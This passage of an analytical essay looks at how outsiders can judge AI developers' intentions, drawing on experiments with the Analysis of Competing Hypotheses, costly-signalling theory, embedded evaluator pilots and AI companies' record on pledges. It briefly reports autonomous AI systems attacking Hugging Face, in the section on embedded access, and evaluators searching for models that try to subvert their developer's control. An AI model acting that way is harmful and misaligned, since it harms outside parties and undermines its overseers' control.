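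The notes also cast doubt on the claim that ACH leaves an audit trail. All 16 analysts without ACH whose reasoning could be traced reached a conclusion that matched their working, compared with 16 of 25 in the ACH group. The other nine reached conclusions that didn't match their matrices, so a supervisor reading those matrices would have misunderstood their reasoning. Only one ACH user applied the rating scale consistently from item to item, compared with four of the nine analysts without ACH for whom this could be judged. ACH's rating scale is vague, which probably explains some of the inconsistency.

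ACH users did work more thoroughly in some ways. Twenty-three of them considered all twelve features, compared with 17 in the other group, and they were far more likely to check whether their conclusion depended on a few assumptions. These habits might matter more on a problem where some of the evidence is wrong. But 16 analysts who had never been taught ACH drew a matrix unprompted, so agencies may be paying to teach some of what analysts already do.

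### Repeated and uncertain evidence

Analysts often receive the same information twice without realising it. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) used a problem with this difficulty to compare ACH with a method that breaks Bayes' rule into smaller steps. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with correlated evidence.

Two of the clues in the problem were perfectly correlated, so the second added no information to the first. ACH users tended to rate them as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. They probably saw two similar rows and copied the ratings from one to the other.

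Karvetski and Mandel used vaguer evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, because critics of these experiments could object that real evidence doesn't arrive as exact percentages. In their online experiment, 227 Canadian graduates judged whether each of six suspects in graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. For each suspect, participants had a background check, which called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants. The informants had the letter-and-number ratings that NATO uses, from "completely reliable" to "reliability cannot be judged".

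These cases have no true answer, so the researchers tested whether people's conclusions followed from their own beliefs. Before seeing any case, participants gave the probability they attached to each phrase and rating. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, and expects a weak informant to be right 55% of the time and a strong one 95% of the time. A background check indicates that a suspect is "likely" a street artist rather than a gang member, so the odds of street artist to gang member start at 3 to 1. The weak informant also says he is a street artist, which multiplies the odds by 55/45, to about 3.7 to 1. The strong informant says he is in a gang, which multiplies them by 5/95, to about 0.19 to 1. This person should give a probability of 84% that the suspect is in a gang.

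Most people were far too cautious. In the case with that pattern of evidence, their own numbers implied an average probability of 71% that the suspect was in a gang, but their answers averaged only 58%. ACH neither helped nor hurt, although Heuer had expected it to make analysts less confident. It also did not make people more consistent. The six cases formed three pairs, and the second case in each pair was the first with the labels switched. The two answers to a pair differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

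ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If a participant thinks an informant is right half the time, that informant's report should have no effect. In the matrices, such reports had about 30% as much effect as reports from a perfectly reliable source, so four of them could outweigh one perfectly reliable report. The control group filled in no matrices, so the experiment doesn't show whether ACH caused the problem or merely failed to prevent it.

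### Is there a bias for the method to cure?

Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches to intelligence analysts, using a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons. She found that ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many people showed confirmation bias, or on how many gave undue weight to information because of when they received it. The possibility that a source was lying had the most influence on people's judgments of credibility.

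Whitesmith's experiment, published in 2019, could have missed a moderate benefit. She calculated that it had a 78% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) but only a 45% chance of detecting a medium one (0.5). Her result is evidence that ACH doesn't transform analysts' thinking, but it is much weaker evidence against a small benefit.

Maegherman and colleagues tested the method on 191 law students in 2020. They gave the students a case in which the suspect looked guilty and let them choose what further evidence to collect. One group learned ACH, while the other received general information about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly asked questions that could show the suspect was innocent, and both became less convinced of his guilt after seeing the answers. ACH made no difference to how guilty they thought he was. Neither group showed much confirmation bias, so the method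 had little to correct. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

In 2024, Dhami and different colleagues published two experiments on confirmation bias and the layout of the matrix. They wrote problems in which people who count only supporting evidence will choose a different hypothesis from people who also count opposing evidence. They gave 161 university students and staff the same information in one of three layouts. Most people who saw Heuer's layout or plain text made the choice that indicates confirmation bias. Most people avoided that choice when the matrix gave each hypothesis its own row instead of its own column. People may find it easier to add up the evidence for a hypothesis when they can read it from left to right.

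In the second experiment, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets all saw Heuer's layout. Two-thirds of them weighed the evidence on both sides, and 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Most of the Dutch group therefore reasoned well with the layout that seemed to mislead the students, so it would be premature to redesign every matrix because of the students' results alone.

Nine people in the Dutch group judged the hypotheses only by the evidence against them, as ACH recommends. Three of the nine changed their answer when the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, compared with 98% of those who weighed evidence for and against. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the objection that ACH ignores useful information.

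Confirmation bias may be worse among people assessing AI companies than among these analysts. Someone who resigned from a company in protest, or who owns its shares, has a strong reason to prefer one answer, whereas a student has no reason to care whether a fictional suspect is guilty. None of these experiments tested whether ACH helps people with a stake in the outcome.

### What does the whole record support?

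Wilcox and Mandel reviewed the research in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024). They found seven articles describing six experiments, and concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgments and may make them worse, although parts of the method might be useful. They advised intelligence organisations not to make ACH or training in it compulsory.

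Mandel also co-wrote three of the experiments described above, so he was partly reviewing his own work. This is less worrying because other researchers found similar results. Whitesmith and Maegherman's team worked separately from him and also found no significant benefit. The MITRE group under Cheikes found one only for novices. An earlier review, published in 2017, concluded that ACH had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reply that the evidence available at the time was equivocal and came from studies with serious weaknesses.

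One pair of studies had real weaknesses. It compared ACH with two other techniques that were not designed for testing hypotheses, and its participants were 27 junior engineers, some of whom in the comparison groups may already have known ACH. ACH users did not consistently come up with more hypotheses or choose better-supported ones. An unpublished study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that analysts were confident that ACH software would make their work more thorough. This shows that they liked it, but analysts can like a method because it feels rigorous, even if it doesn't improve their answers.

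The best-supported part of ACH is comparing each item of evidence with every hypothesis, which helped the British analysts see which features were useful. The experiments give no reason to trust the total at the bottom of the matrix. Someone assessing an AI company could use the comparison step, for example by asking whether a company that only wanted good publicity would also have published a particular safety report.

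#### Small samples

Most of these experiments would have missed a small benefit from ACH, so a result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that there was no effect. With 25 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for half a day of training.

The two largest experiments had a better chance of detecting a modest benefit, but they found none. With 227 participants, Karvetski and Mandel's experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect slightly under 0.4 standard deviations. But those participants received only a one-slide introduction to ACH and instructions at each step, so a supporter can object that they barely knew the method. The British analysts were properly trained, but there were only 50 of them. No experiment has yet combined a large sample with thorough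 training.

#### Artificial problems

Mandel and Dhami accept that their problem was much neater than real intelligence work, where evidence is vague, incomplete and sometimes deceptive. They argue that this should have made ACH look better, and that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed in harder, real cases.

This is a reasonable presumption, but some tools help only with difficult tasks, as a shopping list helps with buying forty things but not two. The tribes problem fitted on a page and supplied every hypothesis and number. ACH is supposed to help people think of hypotheses they would otherwise miss, notice what evidence is absent, and keep track of more information than they can remember. Most of the experiments gave participants the hypotheses, so they could hardly test whether ACH helps people think of new ones. The battleship problem did have 60 items of evidence,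 but it could not measure accuracy because it had no known answer.

Nobody seems to have tested the accuracy of ACH on large amounts of data, so the US government handbook's claim about the method is unsupported rather than disproved. An agency that requires the method should have to show that it works, because filling in a matrix takes time that analysts could spend finding better evidence.

#### Teams

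Heuer hoped that ACH would help analysts work together. The main evidence on this comes from *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006), which describes software for using ACH in groups. Groups whose members started with different views showed less confirmation bias than groups whose members started with the same view, but they did no better than people using the software alone. Pirolli thought that the effort of working together might have cancelled out the benefit, and that a better version of the software could reduce that effort.

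The experiment shows that mixed teams are better than like-minded ones, but because all the groups used ACH, it doesn't show whether the method improves either. A fair test would give half of the teams ACH and let the others discuss the problem freely. This gap matters because an assessment of an AI company might well involve an engineer, a lawyer and an accountant who each understand different evidence, and a matrix could help them even if it does nothing for one person working alone.

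#### AI models

AI models can now fill in a matrix with hundreds of cells in minutes, which removes the objection that ACH takes too much work. *Before the Action* (2026) tests how well 15 language models generate hypotheses across 988 cases. The models answer directly in one mode and can choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH, in the other. Because the models choose their techniques and can combine them, a difference between the two modes wouldn't show what ACH contributes. The benchmark also compares the quality of the hypotheses that models propose, whereas the experiments on people mostly tested how they judge hypotheses they were given.

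Most of the British analysts abandoned the scoring rule. A model that followed every step would avoid that problem, but it would then get the results the rule produces, including the four-way tie between the tribes.

#### Real intentions

The man's tribe in the tribes problem is fixed, but a company's plans can change while an analyst is studying them, and the company may be trying to influence the assessment. The experiments also supplied numbers that no real analyst would have. Participants were told that 25% of a tribe had a certain feature, but an analyst has to estimate what percentage of insincere AI companies publish detailed safety reports. Errors in that estimate could easily matter more than the choice between ACH and some other method of combining the evidence.

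Researchers could test ACH on real intentions without waiting for a catastrophe. They could recruit people who follow the AI industry, randomly assign half to use ACH, and ask both groups for probabilities on decisions that companies will make within the next few months, such as whether a developer will release a model by its announced date or oppose a particular bill. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers could calculate each person's Brier score. They would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the groups. The questions should cover many companies and kinds of decision, because a single change of leadership might determine the answers to ten questions about one company.

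## Which of a developer's actions are evidence of its intentions?

ACH and Bayes' rule both require an analyst to judge how likely a developer would be to take an action if it had one intention rather than another. The theory of costly signalling, from economics and political science, describes which actions can distinguish between the two intentions. It implies that the size of the sacrifice a developer makes by acting matters less than whether a developer with the other intention would be willing to make it too.

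### Why some costs inform and others don't

A careful developer and a careless one can both announce that safety is their top priority without giving anything up, so the announcement has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely helps distinguish them.

Statements that would be just as easy to make if they were false are more useful when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2024) traces this result to the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that communication can be more precise when the players' interests are closer. A developer that tells the government about spies trying to steal its model has little reason to lie, since both want to stop the theft. If a regulator asks the same developer how dangerous the model is, their interests diverge and the answer is less useful.

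A developer's spending isn't automatically evidence of its intentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that donating to a university's AI safety laboratory earns any developer goodwill worth $30 million. Careful and careless developers will both donate if the price is lower than that, and neither will if it is higher, so the donation doesn't help an observer tell them apart. Suppose instead that a developer can earn the same goodwill by letting outside inspectors publish whatever they find. A careful developer expects the findings to cost it $10 million and a careless one expects them to cost $80 million, so only the careful one will let the inspectors in.

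A costly act is informative only if its net cost, after subtracting whatever the actor gains, would be higher for an actor with the other intention. If the careful developer also wanted the laboratory's research and valued it at $10 million, a $35 million donation would cost it only $25 million on net, and so would distinguish it from the other developer.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for national leaders to make a signal costly. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that will lose them support among voters at home only if they fail to follow through. They can also sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In equilibrium, the leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

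Tying hands also changes the later decision, because breaking the promise would now do the leader more harm. Sunk money is evidence of what the leader wanted when spending it, but it gives the leader no new reason to carry on, because stopping won't recover it.

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief on AI from Georgetown's CSET, uses four mechanisms instead of two. The last column below, added here, gives one way an insincere developer could still send each signal.

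| Mechanism | When the sender pays | An example from the brief | How an insincere developer could send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models | Word the promise so loosely that nobody can prove a breach |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | A large investment in testing facilities | Build facilities that its products need anyway |
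| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres | Stop paying once people lose interest |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later actions can offset the cost | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily | Invest for the commercial return |

The brief defines costly signals as those for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That definition doesn't fit sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. The brief also lists licensing requirements under sunk costs. A government that introduces licensing may be signalling something, but a company that buys a compulsory licence shows only that it wants to stay in business.

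### Two language-model releases

The brief's case study of private companies covers OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model, both released in March 2023. With GPT-4, OpenAI published a system card, a long document about the model's dangers and what the company had done about them. CSET thought the card was useful to researchers but did little to convince anyone else of OpenAI's caution, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier and started a rush among its competitors.

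Anthropic held Claude back until another company released a similarly capable product. CSET treated the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, and took the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged. But few people noticed Anthropic's explanation for the delay, which was in the middle of a long document on its website.

Helen Toner, one of the brief's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Directors have good reasons not to praise a competitor, so her praise of Anthropic deserves more weight than the same words from an Anthropic investor, but less than if it came from a satisfied director, because she voted to dismiss Altman a month later.

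The delay itself is weaker evidence than it seems in hindsight, because its strength depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose by waiting. Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone knew how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up little. A small company short of computing power might also have waited because it couldn't have served many customers. An analyst might reasonably judge the delay twice as likely from a careful company as from a careless one, which would raise a 50% probability that Anthropic is careful to 67%.

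Developers can send signals unintentionally, as CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out. OpenAI's rivals concluded from the release of ChatGPT that the company was in a hurry, though OpenAI presumably didn't release it to show that. Unintended signals can be more informative than deliberate ones because nobody designed them to impress an audience.

### When the prize is much larger than the cost

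*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that the gains from a decisive lead might be so large that an aggressive state could accept almost any sacrifice today, wait until it had the lead and then break its promises.

Companies raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a careless developer sees a 5% chance of winning a lead worth $2 trillion, for an expected gain of $100 billion. It would gladly spend $1 billion, or 1% of that gain, on a safety programme if doing so kept regulators away.

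Patell and Guest also note that formal models of signalling assume an actor's intentions never change. But adversaries might expect American aims to become more aggressive as the United States got closer to dominance. Likewise, the sacrifices an AI company made in 2023, when it was small, are limited evidence of what it will do with a thousand times the revenue.

Patell and Guest therefore look for actions that would make later aggression very difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. For a developer, the nearest equivalent might be giving an outside body an irrevocable legal veto over new models. They add that weaker measures may be enough when adversaries aren't sure that the United States will get such a lead or would abuse it. Weaker measures may also be enough for a regulator that needs only some reassurance.

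### Money, people and control

A large data centre is strong evidence of ambition, because a company with modest plans would be unlikely to pay for one. It is almost no evidence about caution, because a developer that meant to stop at the first sign of danger would still need the machines to get that far and to serve its customers in the meantime. Building one also affects the developer's later choices. Mobilising troops shows a country's resolve and puts it in a better position to win a war, and building a data centre likewise shows ambition and makes the next model cheaper to train. If the developer borrowed the money, a pause also becomes more expensive. An analyst would learn much more from how a developer divides its computing power between safety research and making models more capable, but outsiders usually can't see this.

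Safety spending may be better evidence of caution, but companies can have other reasons for it. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. A company might do this because it feared accidents, feared regulation or wanted customers to trust it. An expected investment is also weaker evidence than money already spent.

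Much safety work pays for itself, since customers want models that do as they are told. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Spending on dangers that no customer would notice would be stronger evidence of a developer's intentions.

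Job advertisements are ambiguous for similar reasons. A developer that recruits biologists may want to stop people from making weapons with its model, or to sell the model to drug companies. Departures can be more revealing, especially when the person loses something by leaving. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Few people would do that without misgivings, so his refusal is strong evidence of what he believed about the company, though weaker evidence that he was right.

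Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in 2024 and said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which might have given him a motive to criticize OpenAI, but he might also have gone there because he believed what he said. An analyst should also ask how many safety researchers leave in an ordinary year, since people in this industry change jobs often. The silence of those who left OpenAI before May 2024 is nearly worthless as evidence, because they could have lost their shares if they had criticized the company.

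Corporate structure affects who can make decisions, but the reasons for choosing a structure are often unclear. Founders who keep control of the votes may want to protect a mission from investors, or may like being in charge. Some structures are easy to undo. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began in 2023 as a benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a public purpose as well as profit, but had dropped that status by May 2024. A structure is better evidence of restraint if it gives power to people who don't profit from the company's growth and the founders can't take that power back.

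### Lobbying, releases and research

A developer's support for a safety law is better evidence of its intentions if the law would burden the developer itself. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that required large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such a policy, so complying would take little extra work. It could have endorsed the bill because it wanted good regulation or because it wanted to inconvenience less prepared rivals. Support for a rule likely to delay the developer's own next product would be much more informative.

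Release decisions come closest to a direct test of a developer's caution, but they too have several possible causes. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months in 2019, citing the risk of misuse, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. A developer might also keep its best model private because it can't afford to serve it to millions of people, or because it wants the advantage for itself.

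Sometimes outside pressure forces a developer's decision, which makes the decision weak evidence of the developer's intentions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic shut off everyone's access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department put export controls on them. An observer who saw only the withdrawal might have thought Anthropic was unusually cautious. The best evidence of caution would be a developer delaying a finished product when customers were waiting, a rival had just launched and no official was requiring the delay.

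Stated research goals are limited evidence of a developer's intentions, because careful and careless developers can share them. Both may want to automate AI research, one to get more safety work done and the other to build stronger models first. Even a legally risky statement can be ambiguous. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's filing for its share offering, in which the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Anthropic could face lawsuits for misleading investors, so the filing deserves more weight than a blog post. But lawyers tell companies to disclose every risk they can think of, and the word "may" commits the company to very little.

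Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid progress, but expect companies to be reluctant to share the figures for fear of competitors and regulators. They also think outsiders would judge this automation far less reliably than the companies would. That is an expert opinion, not a test result, but a recent attempt to measure the automation from inside Anthropic supports it.

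### What can insiders see?

Embedded evaluators come from an outside organisation but work inside a developer, where they see material it doesn't publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 as an ordinary outside tester shortly before its release (METR 2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models. METR then placed staff inside Anthropic. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, agreed to a six-week embedded pilot at OpenAI starting in early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms.

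| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Mythos 5.1 | The model for 10 business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview | It could review and edit the summary |
| METR's pilot with four developers | Their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and other non-public information | It approved what METR disclosed |
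| METR inside Anthropic | Internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, plus about fifteen staff interviews | It could redact any non-public information |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected safety evaluations and past transcripts | It approves the staff and any further access, can request redactions, and bars publication of results on internal-only models |

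Access before release matters because some dangers arise long before a model is finished. In 2026, autonomous AI systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

#### Anthropic

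According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. But they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Someone counting job advertisements, without the internal data METR had, is unlikely to be more precise.

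On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six people received company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. A company worried about a race and a company trying to win one would both want to do that, so the redactions do little to distinguish between them.

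Bot Mutiny reported that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. That check could have produced some of the most useful evidence about the company's priorities. Anthropic might have dropped it because the answer was embarrassing or too valuable to competitors, or because so much research serves both purposes that the split would have meant little. Whatever the reason, the omission is worth recording, because readers of the final assessment could otherwise assume that the check had been done.

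Access did allow METR to compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above 2x seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

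The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's own policy recognises dramatic acceleration at a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The published wording could have come from a developer trying to avoid triggering its own threshold, or from an employee shortening an uncertain estimate, especially one that the company thought was too high. Outsiders had only the public version, so they would not have known that the wording needed explaining.

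#### OpenAI

In September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Two months later, the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Six people from Apollo Research are spending four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will look for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, they can tell readers that it declined.

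The evaluators must also involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee it hasn't approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. By December, Apollo Research was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

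Slack messages are more useful for judging a company than for judging its models. Employees arguing about whether to postpone a launch usually aren't writing for a regulator, so their messages are harder to stage than a policy document. Employees would probably write more guardedly if they knew evaluators were reading. Most of the work at OpenAI concerns how models behave, and even an excellent study of that could leave readers with little idea of what executives would do about a bad result.

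#### Is access itself a signal?

Giving outsiders access is riskier for a developer with something to hide, which makes it one of the better signals of a developer's intentions. The signal is weaker if the developer can revoke that access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also considers METR too small and too close to the company socially. During METR's work at Anthropic, one team member declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

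Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything, but evaluators don't need that power to produce useful evidence. Transluce, for example, will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused to show it. An honest company would sometimes refuse for security reasons, but a careless one would probably refuse more often, and what it refused to show would be more revealing.

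### Where is the evidence on Chinese developers thinner?

In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that seemed close to the best American ones and, by its account, had cost far less to develop. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations and many American developers said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, argues that there had been plenty of public signs. Chinese media had profiled the company and its pursuit of human-level AI since 2023, and the American research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its capabilities. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year in vouchers for computing power.

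DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Chinese interviewers in 2023 that the company's aim was human-level AI. He could easily have said this without meaning it, but it seems to have been true. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, had also reportedly spent heavily on about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before American export controls took effect. A hedge fund might want chips for trading, so the purchase alone was ambiguous. Together, the interviews and the chips should have made DeepSeek's ambition fairly clear, though they couldn't have shown that it would succeed.

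The article's list of signs benefits from hindsight. Many Chinese start-ups had flattering profiles and grand ambitions, and an analyst who raised the alarm about all of them would mostly have been wrong. The article acknowledges that much of what the intelligence agencies knew is classified. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by autumn 2024, so parts of the government may have been less surprised than its leaders.

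Official assessments in 2026 suggest that outsiders are still underestimating Chinese developers. Axios reported that China and Japan had approached the frontier faster than intelligence agencies expected. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away rather than years. These judgments are about capability and don't show what any Chinese company would do with a dangerous model.

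When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Companies don't normally admit that their product is behind, so the statement is more credible than a boast. But a developer worried about tighter export controls might prefer to look less threatening. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have much better models that they haven't released.

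Outsiders can examine some Chinese models more closely than American ones, because companies such as DeepSeek let anyone download them. Their reasons for doing this are harder to establish. A company might publish its models because it believes in open research, wants to undercut American rivals, or lacks the chips to serve many customers itself. Analysts of American developers can often check such explanations against court records and what former employees and embedded evaluators report. METR's pilot included no Chinese developer, and DeepSeek, as a private company, doesn't have to publish a prospectus. Two of its competitors, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so more information about them is public.

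American agencies don't necessarily know their own companies well either. The Cipher Brief article criticises the onerous procedures intelligence officers face before they can talk to people in American industry. In both countries, an analyst also has to work out how much of a developer's behaviour is its own choice. The Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic's models were public, but private instructions from Chinese officials to a company might leave no trace a foreigner could find.

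Even a complete record of what a company built might not show what its government intends. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models make it hard to tell what another state intends, because adapting a civilian model for military use is cheap. A foreign analyst could therefore correctly conclude that a Chinese company built a model to sell office software and still not know whether the Chinese army planned to use it.

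## What base rates apply to AI developers?

An analyst may want a starting probability that an AI company will keep its promise to hold back any model that its own tests find too dangerous. The ideal reference class is frontier developers that made this promise, built such a model without adequate safeguards and had to choose whether to hold it back. No publicly documented case clearly fits, so the analyst has to use a wider class, such as AI companies' other pledges, voluntary pledges in other industries, or firms whose founders took outside money. Base rates differ widely among these classes, largely because some promises require a company to give up far more than others do.

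### What AI companies did with earlier pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangers and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text of the commitments, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Meta 67%, an average of 77% for those four. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%.

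A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that did the work without publishing such evidence scores the same as one that did nothing. Some points were easy to earn. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time before discussing their differences. They would have agreed 50% of the time by tossing coins, so there was a lot of room for judgment about what counted as keeping a commitment.

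The scores were much lower on some commitments than on others. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which customers want to know anyway. Only two showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority, and 11 gave no evidence of protecting their models' weights (the trained parameters). The average score for protecting weights was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that can't be right, because only five companies scored anything and none met all three indicators.) Some companies may have had good reasons to keep quiet about security, but 77% is probably still too high a starting point for a promise that would require a large sacrifice from a company.

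The next large set of pledges came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how they would handle severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set the deadline as the next summit, in France in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the original 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge by then. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Samsung had published something other than a framework, and the other six had published nothing.

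The success rate is therefore 38% if success means doing everything on time, and 60% if it only means publishing a framework eventually. xAI, for example, had only a draft at the deadline and finished its framework that August. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight of the 20 as having failed, including all three Chinese signatories.

Publishing a document is fairly easy, but the Seoul signatories also made a harder promise, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 companies' frameworks. By June 2026, four of those eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future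 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for that index, using public material and a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. These views could easily affect the grades but matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. The index did not cover Magic, G42, Microsoft or Nvidia, the other four companies with halting conditions.

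### Was Anthropic's promise broken?

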